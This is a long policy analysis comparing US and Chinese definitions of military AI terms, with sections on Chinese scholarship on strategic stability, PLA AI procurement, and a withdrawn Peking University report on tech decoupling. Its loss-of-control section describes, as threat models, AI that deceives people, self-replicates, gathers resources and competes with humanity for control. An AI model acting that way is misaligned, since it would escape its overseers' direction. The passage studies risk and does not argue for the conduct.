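Both teams used their own government's wording where they could, and a joint definition would often have required one of them to depart from that wording. Neither had the authority to do that on its government's behalf, which is probably another reason they wrote separate definitions. Brookings notes that official policy will supersede its definitions.

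The American team relied most on Pentagon documents, including the military dictionary and the directive on autonomous weapons. It filled gaps with reports from government bodies and think tanks. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) cites the Chinese military's 2011 dictionary, a military encyclopedia, national technical standards and China's submission to international talks on autonomous weapons. The entry on trustworthy AI closely follows the language of Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. Where no official definition existed, the Chinese scholars wrote their own. For example, they compiled the entry on "intelligent weapons" from 20 years of Chinese academic work.

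### Autonomous weapons

The American definition, from the Pentagon's directive, covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets on its own after someone has switched it on. Weapons that a human supervises and can override also count.

The Chinese glossary has no comparable test. Its entry on autonomous weapons consists of passages from China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). China submitted the paper to a group of government experts who meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The paper argues that autonomy in a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern and that general bans could weaken countries' legitimate defense. It therefore proposes to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

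- **Lethality:** it carries a payload sufficient to kill.
- **Full autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- **No means of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of the conditions or the target.
- **Self-evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and gains abilities beyond what people expected.

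China suggests a legal ban on weapons with all five characteristics. An acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, but it must remain under human control and comply with the laws of war, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. Each country would choose how to regulate acceptable weapons.

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that circles an area until it finds a target. The operator chooses the area and sets the munition to look for tanks. It then picks a tank and dives at it, unless the operator calls it back. The table compares this weapon with the same weapon without a radio link.

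| Test | Munition that can be recalled | Munition with no radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Selects and attacks targets without further intervention (American definition) | Yes | Yes |
| Lethality | Yes | Yes |
| Full autonomy | No, the operator can intervene | Yes, after launch |
| No means of termination | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, it looks for tanks | No, it looks for tanks |
| Self-evolution | No | No |
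| China's "unacceptable" class | Outside | Outside |
| China's "acceptable" class | Inside, if its use is lawful | Outside, because nobody can suspend it |

Both munitions are autonomous weapons under the American definition, but China's proposed ban would cover neither. The one without a radio link does not fit either Chinese class. China's paper does not explain how to treat weapons outside both classes, although some could easily hit the wrong target with nobody able to stop them.

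*China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, quotes researchers who concluded that China had set an extremely high threshold for legal regulation of these weapons. Chinese delegates told the researchers that they did not consider China's definition narrow. They thought weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. But to meet the definition, a weapon would also have to kill indiscriminately and develop in ways its makers did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so a ban would restrict China very little.

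The American definition is broader, but it doesn't prohibit anything. The Pentagon's directive allows autonomous weapons if people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A treaty could therefore use the American definition to decide which weapons it covers and a version of the Chinese list to decide which it bans. The hard part would be agreeing on how many features a banned weapon must have. If lethality and the lack of any means of termination were enough, the treaty would ban the munition without a radio link.

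Seven European governments have proposed a simpler rule, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. They want to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons. This resembles China's two-part scheme, but the European ban doesn't require a weapon to be indiscriminate or able to evolve.

Governments will soon have to choose among such definitions. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's members failed in November 2026 to agree on negotiating a binding treaty. They instead asked the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and postponed deciding its legal form. The convention works by consensus, so either China or the United States could block a definition it disliked. The United States also prefers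 voluntary norms, which better definitions alone would not change.

### Meaningful human control

Neither team took its definition of meaningful human control from its government. The American one comes from a 2015 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It has three parts:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
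2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon for effective control, and the operators have proper training.

According to the Chinese entry, the phrase is not an official military term. The scholars understand it to mean that a human must confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as target verification, aiming and the moment before a strike, and that the weapon must not rely only on its sensors or its own judgment.

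The American definition is mainly about how well people understand a decision, while the Chinese one is about when they make it. A trained operator who knows the area and the munition well could meet the American standard with a single decision to launch. That would not meet the Chinese standard, because nobody would confirm the particular tank before the strike. But a badly trained operator who pressed "confirm" at every stage without understanding the screen could meet the Chinese standard and fail the American one. Sun Chenghao, a member of the Chinese working group, has elsewhere criticized this kind of formal approval. The Chinese glossary's entry on controllability also goes beyond confirmation, requiring that people be able to supervise, evaluate and stop an AI system and bear final responsibility for it.

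The scholars' definition seems stricter about timing than their government's position. China's working paper requires that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon, but not that they confirm each strike. The glossary labels the term unofficial, so the Chinese government could still reject the stricter definition.

This difference would matter in a treaty. Jurist reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". If a treaty used the phrase without defining it, one army could launch the munition after a careful briefing and exercise no further control over it. Another army, following the Chinese scholars' reading, would need a working radio link until just before impact, so an enemy could make the weapon unusable by jamming the link.

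### Catastrophic and existential risk

The teams discussed more than 20 terms in Munich in February 2025, including catastrophic and existential risk, according to CISS. A month later, the American team defined both with numbers. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would do at least one of the following:

- permanently harm 20% or more of a nation's population
- immediately make half or more of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even if only for a time

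An existential risk has the same thresholds for the whole world.

The American team took these figures from *How Much Is Enough?*, a book by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith about American defense planning in the 1960s. Planners used similar percentages to decide how much damage American nuclear forces had to be able to inflict on the Soviet Union to deter an attack. Because the figures were meant for nuclear war, they fit some AI risks badly. An engineered disease that killed 10 million Americans would not count as catastrophic, because that is only about 3% of the population. But a cyberattack that shut down half the country's infrastructure for a day would count, even if few people died.

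The American definition of existential risk could include a disaster that left most people unharmed and allowed a full recovery. Many writers use the term more narrowly, for human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization.

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) announced that the two sides had proposed 20 terms and that each had defined nine. The announcement does not include the Chinese definitions, so it does not show whether the Chinese team also used numbers. An official passage that CISS quoted later in 2025 refers to risks that could threaten humanity's "survival and development" but gives no percentages. Without a percentage, officials are free to decide which risks are serious enough, and outsiders have no figure to check those decisions against.

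Whether the difference matters depends on how a treaty uses the terms. Governments can express concern about catastrophic risk without setting a numerical threshold. A duty to warn other countries would need one, but the American threshold is too high if a country has to wait for the damage to occur before giving a warning. A rule based on a model's dangerous abilities would give other countries more time to act.

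In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) argues that countries and companies compete to define AI risk in ways that suit their own interests. Dong regards this competition as a necessary way of learning about an uncertain technology, and hopes that varied approaches to governance will eventually lead to better coordination.

### Loss of control

The American entry on loss of control is a single sentence describing a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Possible causes include misalignment, in which the system pursues unintended goals, and its ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself.

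The Chinese entry, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), is several pages long. Its author, Li Qiang, directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. Li found no established Chinese definition of "loss of control" for AI, so he began with the ordinary meaning of "control" and treated loss of control as its opposite.

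Li defines loss of control as a system no longer following established rules or human intentions, or people no longer being able to manage it. The definition joins these two conditions with "or", so either is enough. Suppose a targeting program mistakes a school bus for an army truck, and the operator notices and switches the program off. This could count as loss of control under Li's definition, because the program failed to do what people intended. It would not count under the American definition, because the operator could still oversee and stop the program.

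Li relies heavily on the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, guidance that Chinese cybersecurity bodies issued in September 2025. He quotes a passage about AI that suddenly becomes much more intelligent, gathers resources, copies itself and becomes self-aware, and may then compete with humanity for control. The American entry includes self-replication but not self-awareness. Li's final definition does not mention self-awareness either, so the two definitions differ less on this point than the quoted passage suggests.

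Another passage from the framework widens the term much further. It warns that extremists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Li's entry lists this as a loss of control over knowledge and capabilities, even though the AI might be doing exactly what its user asked. English-speaking experts would usually call this misuse, and the American definition does not cover it.

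The breadth of Li's definition would matter if China and the United States agreed to report loss-of-control incidents to each other. Taken literally, it would require reports of many ordinary malfunctions and perhaps of terrorist plots, while the American definition would cover far fewer cases. American officials might then accuse China of burying serious warnings among trivial ones, and Chinese officials might accuse the United States of hiding accidents.

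The American glossary has a separate entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". It includes cases in which governments use an AI weapon and then cannot tell which of their own actions will escalate the conflict, even if the weapon is working as intended. A reporting agreement limited to loss of control would not cover such a crisis, which could be more dangerous than a malfunction.

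### Li's analogy with armed groups

Li also suggests borrowing two tests from international law and applying them to AI systems instead of armed groups. Courts have used the tests to decide when a state is responsible for the actions of an armed group it supports. The "overall control" test requires that the state help organize, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, in addition to funding, training or equipping it. The "effective control" test is stricter and, as Li describes it, requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular actions in question.

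The choice of test could decide who is responsible for an accident. Suppose a state sends a swarm of AI drones to attack an airfield, and the drones also bomb a nearby hospital. The state would have had overall control because it planned the mission and supplied the drones, but the victims could not prove effective control because the state gave no order to bomb the hospital. A treaty that adopted the stricter test, effective control, would make it easier for states to escape responsibility by giving their drones more autonomy.

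A deeper problem with the analogy is that a drone swarm is part of a state's equipment, whereas an armed group consists of people who make their own choices and may not belong to the state's forces. Courts need these tests for such groups, but a state is already responsible for what its armed forces do with their weapons. Treating the swarm like an independent group could therefore weaken existing law, and it would conflict with the Chinese glossary's own principle that humans bear final responsibility for AI. Li's tests are more useful for describing degrees of control than for assigning blame.

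### Differences in wording

Many other differences would cause little trouble in a treaty because negotiators could resolve them with a translation note. The Chinese scholars explain that the nearest Chinese equivalent to "chain of command" is "command relationship", but both entries describe authority passing from higher to lower levels. The American team separates "controllability" from "governability", which includes the ability to switch a system off. The Chinese glossary puts both ideas under "controllability".

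Similar wording can also hide a disagreement. Both glossaries use nearly the same words to define an unmanned system as an electro-mechanical system that performs missions with no human operator aboard. Only the American entry excludes missiles, rockets and artillery. If a treaty limited "unmanned systems", the two countries might disagree about whether it covered a cruise missile.

Translation causes problems even within Li's entry, which CISS published in both languages. In a passage on preventing loss of control, the English version says developers "will be required" to test their models regularly, while the Chinese version says only that developers test them regularly. An American negotiator who read only the English could think China had announced a new legal duty.

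The most important of the small differences may be in the definitions of transparency. Both concern how much people can find out about an AI system, but the Chinese one adds that transparency must not harm national interests. A government could use that condition to refuse almost any inspection of its military AI. The American definition has no such exception, although the Pentagon would be just as reluctant to show its software to Chinese inspectors.

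## Chinese scholars on military AI and strategic stability

Chinese scholars usually consider which uses of military AI make war more likely in terms of strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first. Many think AI could weaken that stability, and they recommend talks and human control. Meanwhile, the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is experimenting with AI in almost every part of its work.

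### Qi Haotian's three levels

Qi Haotian, deputy head of security studies at Peking University's School of International Studies, argues in an essay for the June 2026 CISS report by Xiao and colleagues that AI makes armies both more effective and more dangerous. In Qi's view, the danger is greater for whole campaigns than for single weapons, and greatest for nuclear forces.

At the tactical level, AI sorts intelligence, gives drones more independence and shortens the time between spotting a target and firing at it. China and the United States compete most directly at this level, since each wants faster and more accurate weapons than the other. Qi considers the effects of these uses limited because they are fairly narrow, but he warns that a local failure could spread.

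The operational level covers campaigns across a region. Software combines reports from ships, aircraft, satellites and ground units, and helps a commander decide which forces should act. If both sides have such systems, each can respond to the other's moves much sooner, and an isolated incident could become a battle before senior officers know what happened. Qi adds that a fast-moving battlefield may "seduce" commanders. A system that offers a quick and apparently precise strike can make acting look safer than waiting.

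At the strategic level, where AI affects nuclear deterrence, Qi worries about a machine launching missiles, but also about flawed data, a cyberattack or a deepfake misleading a leader. These could enter at any of the many points where AI is used in the large systems of people and computers that inform the leader. The 2024 Biden–Xi statement does not cover this second danger.

Qi also thinks the rivalry is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which two states that only want to be safe frighten each other into arming. In his view, both countries hope to use AI to shift the balance in their own favor, and they could "win the race but lose security". If he is right, reassurance has limited value, because each side would be correct to suspect the other of seeking an advantage.

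### From better surveillance to "use it or lose it"

A nuclear power deters attack mainly through its ability to retaliate after one, which strategists call second-strike capability. Some of its weapons must survive the first blow, and mobile launchers and submarines survive largely because the enemy can't find them. Qi's argument about AI can be set out in four steps:

1. AI helps the stronger side combine satellite images and other signals, so it finds more of the weaker side's hidden weapons.
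2. The stronger side may then hope to destroy most of them in one attack, a temptation it did not have before.
3. The weaker side begins to doubt that enough of its weapons would survive.
4. In a crisis, the weaker side feels pressure to launch them before it loses them.

This can happen even if neither government wants a war. The third step also depends on what the weaker side believes, so exaggerated claims about AI surveillance could be almost as dangerous as the actual capability.

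Qi proposes that both countries promise never to use nuclear weapons first. If the weaker side trusted that promise, it would have less reason to fear a nuclear first strike and could safely wait. China has had a no-first-use policy since its first nuclear test in 1964, while the United States has never adopted one, so in practice the proposal would require a change in US policy.

Accurate conventional missiles can also destroy launchers, and a no-first-use pledge would not forbid such attacks. In *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026), a survey of Chinese writing on the subject, Jingdong Yuan reports that Beijing has called for agreements that countries will not use AI-enabled weapons against each other's strategic assets. Such an agreement would forbid some of these attacks, although it would again be hard to verify.

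Qi's most practical idea is a communication channel for accidents involving military AI. Officials would use it only to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real, whether it is spreading and whether someone has faked it, and would leave blame for later. A standard message would state the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident the sender is about who caused it, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain it. Governments could agree on this format without first agreeing on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

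### Where other scholars agree and differ

Ding Yi and Fudan University's Jiang Tianjiao reach a similar conclusion about nuclear forces in a 2025 article that Yuan summarizes. They argue that American surveillance could find Chinese launch sites on land and at sea and expose them to conventional or nuclear strikes. They also argue that AI can improve missile defense by making early warning more accurate. Missile defense might then stop the few Chinese missiles left after an American first strike, even though it could never stop a full attack.

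Other scholars explain why the two countries may find it hard to show restraint. Yuan cites Chen Qi, a deputy director of CISS, and Zhu Rongsheng, among others, for the point that major powers will seek the ability to disarm a rival even if they don't intend to use it, because they suspect the rival of doing the same. Yuan also cites Zhang Dongdong, among others, on the separate problem that neither side can predict what the other's AI will recommend, because even the AI's owner may not understand how it reaches a conclusion.

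Scholars inside the Chinese military have also warned about arms races. Shi Haiming and two co-authors at the National University of Defense Technology argued in 2024 that autonomous weapons would make it easier for an "individual hegemonic country", plainly the United States, to intervene abroad. In the same article, they predicted that groups of unmanned systems would become the "main actors" in warfare. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) quote both passages in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American think tank RAND.

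Yet Yuan finds that Chinese experts are generally confident that nuclear stability will hold. Nuclear powers can put their weapons in stronger shelters, hide them better and build more of them. Militaries have also so far used AI in nuclear forces only tentatively. China is rapidly expanding its own arsenal, which makes a disarming strike harder. The disagreement with Qi therefore depends largely on whether AI improves at finding weapons faster than engineers improve at protecting them. Public sources can't settle that, because governments keep both abilities secret.

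The scholars also differ from some military writers about China's aims. Jinghan Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025) finds considerable admiration for American leadership in AI and more interest in catching up than in overtaking. But Yuan cites Chinese arguments that AI will let the PLA "overtake on the curve", as a racing driver passes a rival on a bend. The difference matters because a government that wants parity has more reason to accept limits than one that expects to win.

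### Autonomous weapons and the laws of war

At a panel that CISS co-hosted in Beijing in July 2025, Gregory Gordon of Peking University's School of Transnational Law said that AI threatens three core principles of the laws of war: distinction, proportionality and precaution (CISS, 2025). Precaution requires an army to take practical steps to spare civilians. A flawed algorithm may misidentify a civilian as a soldier, which undermines distinction. Old data may lead to disproportionate harm, for example if a crowd has gathered since a drone last photographed the target.

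Gordon called for binding rules that would ban fully autonomous weapons and strictly regulate semi-autonomous ones. This goes well beyond the Chinese government's proposal, which would ban only weapons that combine five unusual features. His speech shows that a professor at a Chinese university can take a stricter public position than the government, at least on a question where Beijing already supports a ban in principle.

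Zeng Yi told the same panel that a drone swarm may be too much for a human operator to follow. He also said that responsibility always lies with people, never with machines. These two points are hard to reconcile. If no operator can follow the swarm, legal responsibility must fall on someone else, such as the commander who chose to use it or the official who approved it.

AI that only gives advice raises similar questions. Zhang Weihua's 2025 article in the *Chinese Review of International Law* examines AI in military decision-making, and Yuan cites it when describing Chinese concern that faster target selection may cause unlawful civilian deaths. A rule limited to autonomous weapons would not address this danger, because a person formally approves each strike.

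### Two scenarios from the China–Europe dialogue

AI decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions to a commander, were a main subject of the dialogue that CISS held with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in 2024 and 2025. Over four meetings, Chinese and European experts from think tanks, universities, technology companies and international organizations first listed risks, then worked through two scenarios, and finally proposed measures.

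The maritime scenario concerned a decision-support system that misidentifies a civilian vessel. Suppose a warship's system labels a fishing boat hostile because its training data included few boats of that type. The officer on watch has little time and trusts the label, so the warship fires. The boat's home country sees an unprovoked attack on civilians. Its coast guard calls the other country's coast guard, which knows nothing about the navy's ship, and both governments send more vessels to the area.

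Participants identified weaknesses at each stage of such an incident. The data may be incomplete or biased, and better data would make an initial mistake less likely. Automation may leave too little room for judgment. Agencies and countries also have no standard procedure for talking to each other afterward, and having one would help stop a mistake from becoming a confrontation.

Qi's message form would suit this case well. The navy could report within minutes that its system had probably made an error and that it had switched the system off. However, the navy would have to admit a fault that an enemy might exploit, and the other government might dismiss the message as an excuse. Officials would probably need to practice using the channel in calm periods before either side trusted it.

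In the land scenario, an army's use of AI-enabled weapons in a conflict zone has unintended consequences. The experts discussed whether to look for the cause in the algorithm, the operators or the people who oversee their decisions. They also distinguished design standards from operating policy. If a weapon can't tell an ambulance from an army truck, engineers may need to redesign it. If it works as tested but a commander sends it into a crowded town, the army needs stricter rules on where to use it, because new software won't solve the problem.

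The experts proposed that governments gradually introduce confidence-building measures, which lower the chance of one state misreading another. Governments would first deal with technical faults such as bias and unreliability, and explain their different approaches to one another. They would also exchange information about incidents and serious vulnerabilities in time to respond. The measures would apply throughout a system's life, including its design, testing and use.

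The dialogue's summary also recommends slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages. That would help in the maritime case, but speed is a main reason for buying the software. A navy that waited while its rival did not could lose a battle, so each would want proof that the other was waiting too. Such cases may be easier to discuss with Europe because it is not China's main military rival, but an agreement between China and European states would not cover the United States.

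Private companies develop much of the technology, so governments may have less direct control over it than they did over earlier weapons. The experts wanted a clearer division of responsibility between states and companies but did not propose one.

### Two meetings with military researchers in 2026

CISS also discusses these subjects with researchers from the Chinese armed forces. The National Defense University, which trains senior officers, attended CISS's forum on 14 January 2026. According to CISS, one session covered the limits of military AI and possible red lines, and another considered how arms control for AI might work. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel now at CISS, chaired the arms control session.

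The seminar on 1 July dealt only with military AI. According to CISS (2026), participants came from institutions including the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institute. Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, described the informal consultations the UN held in June and recommended priorities for future talks, so researchers from the Chinese military could hear about the UN process directly from him.

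One session covered Article 36, a treaty provision that requires states to review whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. Participants discussed whether this requirement applies to autonomous weapons. These weapons are harder to review because updates or further training can change their software afterward, so a state might need to repeat the review several times during a weapon's life.

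CISS names no serving officer at either meeting. It names the July speakers without their employers and does not attribute opinions to them. The meetings show that military researchers and civilian scholars discuss AI's risks together, but the published accounts do not show whether the military researchers agreed with the scholars or took any recommendation back to the PLA.

### What the PLA asks companies to build

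Procurement notices give a more direct view of what the PLA wants. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of CSET, a Georgetown research center, drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to help find and translate the requests, then read a large share themselves.

The requests cover land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Many concern submarines, including some for software to recognize underwater targets from sonar. Others are for decision-support systems to predict political events from news and social media. The PLA has a particular reason to want those systems, because Chinese leaders doubt the judgment of its officers. Most contracts were small, and many allowed only three to six months, which suggests the PLA is trying many ideas quickly.

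Several requests match dangers that Chinese scholars describe. The table's last row also includes a test at the National University of Defense Technology. Chinese state television reported the test in January 2026, and Wang and colleagues describe it.

| Danger that scholars describe | What the PLA has requested or tested |
|---|---|
| Surveillance that finds hidden nuclear forces | Better detection of submarines |
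| Commanders who rely on flawed advice | Software that forecasts events and helps set military objectives |
| Deepfakes that mislead leaders in a crisis | A "fake sample library" drawing on text in at least ten languages |
| Operators who can't keep track of a drone swarm | Control of more than 80 aircraft at once; a test in which one person controlled more than 200 drones |

The first row is the most important for strategic stability. American submarines that carry nuclear missiles are the part of the American arsenal most likely to survive an attack. Even if the PLA mainly wants to find the submarines that would fight in a war over Taiwan, a sensor network that can find those might also find the ones that carry nuclear missiles, and American planners would have to consider that. China would then create the same fear that Ding and Jiang attribute to American surveillance.

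The notices in the study are good evidence of what the PLA wants but weak evidence of its capabilities, because a request does not show that a company delivered a working product or that any unit uses it. The set contains no classified documents and no requests for major weapons. Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual notices, which are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check their reading.

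### What military journals discuss

Wang and colleagues at RAND looked at more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. Most of the research concerned the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Military authors want AI to speed up each step, connect the services and coordinate swarms. They also often write about supplies and repairs, where some units already use AI to manage warehouses. Wang and colleagues found plans and research for faster kill chains, but no evidence of use in operations.

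The military authors worry about scarce data, false output from language models, officers who don't understand the software, and enemies who feed it fake signals. They mostly fear that these problems could lead to defeat, while Qi and other civilian scholars, who discuss many of the same problems, fear that they could start or widen a war.

The RAND team found little in the 16 journals about escalation, AI that escapes human control or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It suggests that military researchers may not take these risks seriously, may discuss them only in secret journals or may leave them to civilians. The choice of journals is probably another reason, since they include *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, and engineering journals in any country would contain little about the causes of nuclear war.

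Older military writing also shows some interest in the subject. In 2021 *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, published an article that called AI a key variable for global strategic stability, according to Yuan's references. The RAND study shows that research on making weapons faster receives far more attention in these journals than research on keeping a conflict under control, but it does not show that Chinese officers never think about escalation.

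### China's position on responsible military AI

Chinese diplomats support limits on military AI in general terms. In October 2025 they told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that countries should show restraint in developing AI weapons and obey the laws of war. The next month, the government wrote in a white paper that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and keep the relevant weapons under their control.

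Beijing has been less willing to accept commitments from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which began in The Hague in 2023. China supported the first summit's general call to action but declined to endorse the more detailed document from the second, in Seoul in 2024. In February 2026, neither China nor the United States endorsed the third summit's declaration. Yuan calls China's position "ambivalent" and reports a common explanation that Beijing wants as much freedom as possible to compete with the United States.

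A preference for national discretion may also be a factor. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, find that Chinese debate tends to replace universal ethics with a framework based on sovereignty, which would give each state more freedom to decide what responsible use means. This fits China's proposal that countries regulate "acceptable" autonomous weapons for themselves.

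Qi wants China and the United States to support international rules through the UN or among the five permanent members of its Security Council. He would accept a modest start, such as a shared principle that armies should use AI weapons only under certain conditions. A principle that left those conditions undefined would forbid nothing, but it might give diplomats a reason to keep meeting.

### Calls for restraint during a build-up

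In an American procurement study, Probasco and colleagues contrast China's stated opposition to the weaponization of space with the PLA's requests for help in tracking and possibly targeting satellites. In an earlier paper, *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) found "many shades of grey" in China's ideas about human control, despite its repeated support for a legal ban on autonomous weapons.

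Several scholars respond by criticizing the United States. Xiao Qian of CISS writes that Washington now talks of "winning the AI race" and uses export controls and investment restrictions against China, which makes cooperation on safety harder. Xiao asks Washington to change its attitude but does not ask the same of Beijing. Ding and Jiang also present American military AI as the source of the threat to the nuclear balance.

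Jiang also used Washington's dispute with Anthropic as an example. The company refused to let the government use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the government told agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. According to Fudan Development Institute's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Jiang told *China Daily* that large language models still have serious shortcomings in predictability, stability and security. Those shortcomings are a good reason to keep the models away from weapons, but they matter equally for the PLA, which has asked suppliers for systems that use the Chinese model DeepSeek.

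The Georgetown researchers' own work partly supports the scholars. In an article for *Foreign Affairs*, reproduced as QOSHE's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), they write that several Chinese projects resemble American ones. The Pentagon also wants thousands of cheap drones and a network that links sensors and weapons across its services. The researchers conclude that the United States should experiment faster, which is the kind of response Qi expects from two rivals who each fear falling behind.

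American conduct helps explain why China is building these systems, but it does not show that China is restraining itself. Qi's essay is weak where it describes China's approach as "somewhat more explicitly regulatory" than the American one, because its Chinese examples are diplomatic papers and proposals addressed to all countries. Its main American example is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which binds the American military and requires senior officials to review some of these weapons before development and again before deployment. Qi cites no published Chinese rule that binds the PLA in the same way.

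Chinese scholars also write in much more detail about American and Russian programs than about China's. Yuan found hardly any public discussion of how China might use AI in nuclear command. Secrecy rules are a likely reason.

Qi is more candid than most about that competition, writing that neither country is willing to look weak in military AI and that recognizing a common danger will not by itself stop each from reacting to the other. By his reasoning, appeals for restraint are unlikely to slow the PLA's purchases unless an agreement also limits the United States.

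## Peking University and the withdrawn report on technological decoupling

Chinese scholars seldom publish frank accounts of their country's weaknesses in technologies that matter for security. Researchers at Peking University published one on 30 January 2022, an eight-page comparison of China and the United States. They concluded that China would probably lose more than the United States from "decoupling", the breaking of technological ties between the two countries. The text disappeared from their institute's website within a week.

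### Wang Jisi and his institute

The Institute of International and Strategic Studies belongs to Peking University's School of International Studies. Wang Jisi, one of China's best-known specialists on the United States, led it and the center that preceded it from 2007 to 2022. The annual report *回顾 2021 · 展望 2022* (2021) lists the bodies that have commissioned research from the institute, including the Party's central foreign affairs office, the foreign ministry, the National Defense University and the Academy of Military Sciences. The institute's council included a retired air force lieutenant general and China's serving ambassador in London. The institute received state grants as well as money from the China–United States Exchange Foundation, whose head, Tung Chee-hwa, was a vice chair of China's top political advisory body.

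The institute was already studying technology in 2021. It held a seminar on AI and US-China competition in July, and in September its scholars visited Huawei's research center in Beijing to discuss AI and 5G mobile networks. It also completed a project for the office of the Party's cyberspace commission. A separate university-funded project on technology competition between great powers had produced five sub-reports and a general report. The January text, which its authors presented as a shortened interim report, may have come from that project.

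### What the researchers compared

Wang oversaw the study. Normile (2022), in *A Beijing think tank offered a frank review of China’s technological weaknesses*, names a doctoral student and two research assistants as the other contributors, while Asia Times counts five.

The report compared China and the United States in information technology, AI and aerospace, using measures such as citations, patents, research spending and the movement of researchers. The published version did not include the supporting data, so readers could not check the comparisons. The report concluded overall that China trails the United States in most fields, keeps pace in a few and leads in very few.

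In AI, the researchers judged that the United States led in chips and algorithms, and that China was strong in computer vision and in face and speech recognition. They were most pessimistic about talent. According to their figures, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*, 34 percent of China's top AI talent had stayed to work in China and 56 percent had gone to the United States. Of the Chinese who had studied in the United States, 88 percent remained there and 10 percent returned. The researchers did not give a source for these numbers. They saw no sign that worsening US-China relations were bringing AI scientists home.

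The researchers judged that China would lose more than the United States, but they did not calculate the costs. American sanctions had already disrupted research and daily operations at Chinese companies, while the researchers saw "no apparent impact" on the American information technology industry. They expected Washington to keep ties only in products with little technology or added value, and to form an alliance of "tech democracies" that would make it harder for China to buy key components elsewhere. China would therefore lose access to things it could not yet make or easily replace.

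This argument is stronger in the short term than in the long term. An American company that can't sell to China loses income it could have spent on research, and a Chinese company that can't buy American chips has a reason to develop its own. The researchers allowed for some of this, writing that China's losses "may be greater at present" and that it could become self-sufficient in some core technologies. The China Project's *Why did a Peking University paper on China's tech deficiencies get deleted?* criticized them for saying too little about global supply chains, markets, legal protection for inventions, and trust.

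Their advice was conventional. China should keep academic exchanges open, spend more on research, cooperate internationally and do more to train and retain talent.

### How the text disappeared

The institute posted the text on a Sunday, and Chinese media and analysts shared it. Media in Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States picked it up on Tuesday and Wednesday, and by Thursday, 3 February, it was gone from the institute's website, according to Asia Times. On Friday, the day the Winter Olympics opened in Beijing, the messaging app WeChat showed a notice that the author had deleted it (South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*). The China Project reported that the text was online for less than a day, which doesn't fit these dates.

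The institute gave no reason for the withdrawal at the time, and neither it nor Wang answered Normile's questions. Denis Simon, a specialist on Chinese science policy at Duke University, thought the motive was probably political, because a Peking University report had said China was vulnerable. The China Project suggested the reason was that the report had cast doubt on China's national innovation plans. Both explanations are plausible, but they come from outsiders.

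The WeChat notice suggests that the institute's own account removed the text, but university or Party officials could have told it to. The timing makes foreign coverage a likely trigger, although officials may have been slow to notice the text during the Lunar New Year holiday. It seems less likely that the researchers had second thoughts about publishing unfinished work without data, because Wang later published very similar conclusions, again without data.

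The leadership probably already knew about these weaknesses. Asia Times notes that an official advisory committee had sent the central government a secret report on technological self-sufficiency the year before. If officials objected to the Peking University report, it was probably because of the publicity.

### No visible punishment

Wang kept a high profile. On 22 February, during a five-week visit to the United States, he spoke in Washington at a public online CSIS event, *A Beijinger in Washington* (2022). Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, received him in New York on 2 March and gave him a copy of his new book on AI.

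The institute also stayed in favor. Its next annual report, *回顾 2022 · 展望 2023*, records that in April the foreign ministry named it a key partner for policy research for 2022–2024, its fifth such appointment since 2009. Technological competition with the United States was evidently not off limits as a subject. In July the institute held another seminar comparing Chinese and American technology, covering semiconductors and aerospace. The six student projects it chose that year were all on technology or the digital economy, and two of them examined American chip alliances.

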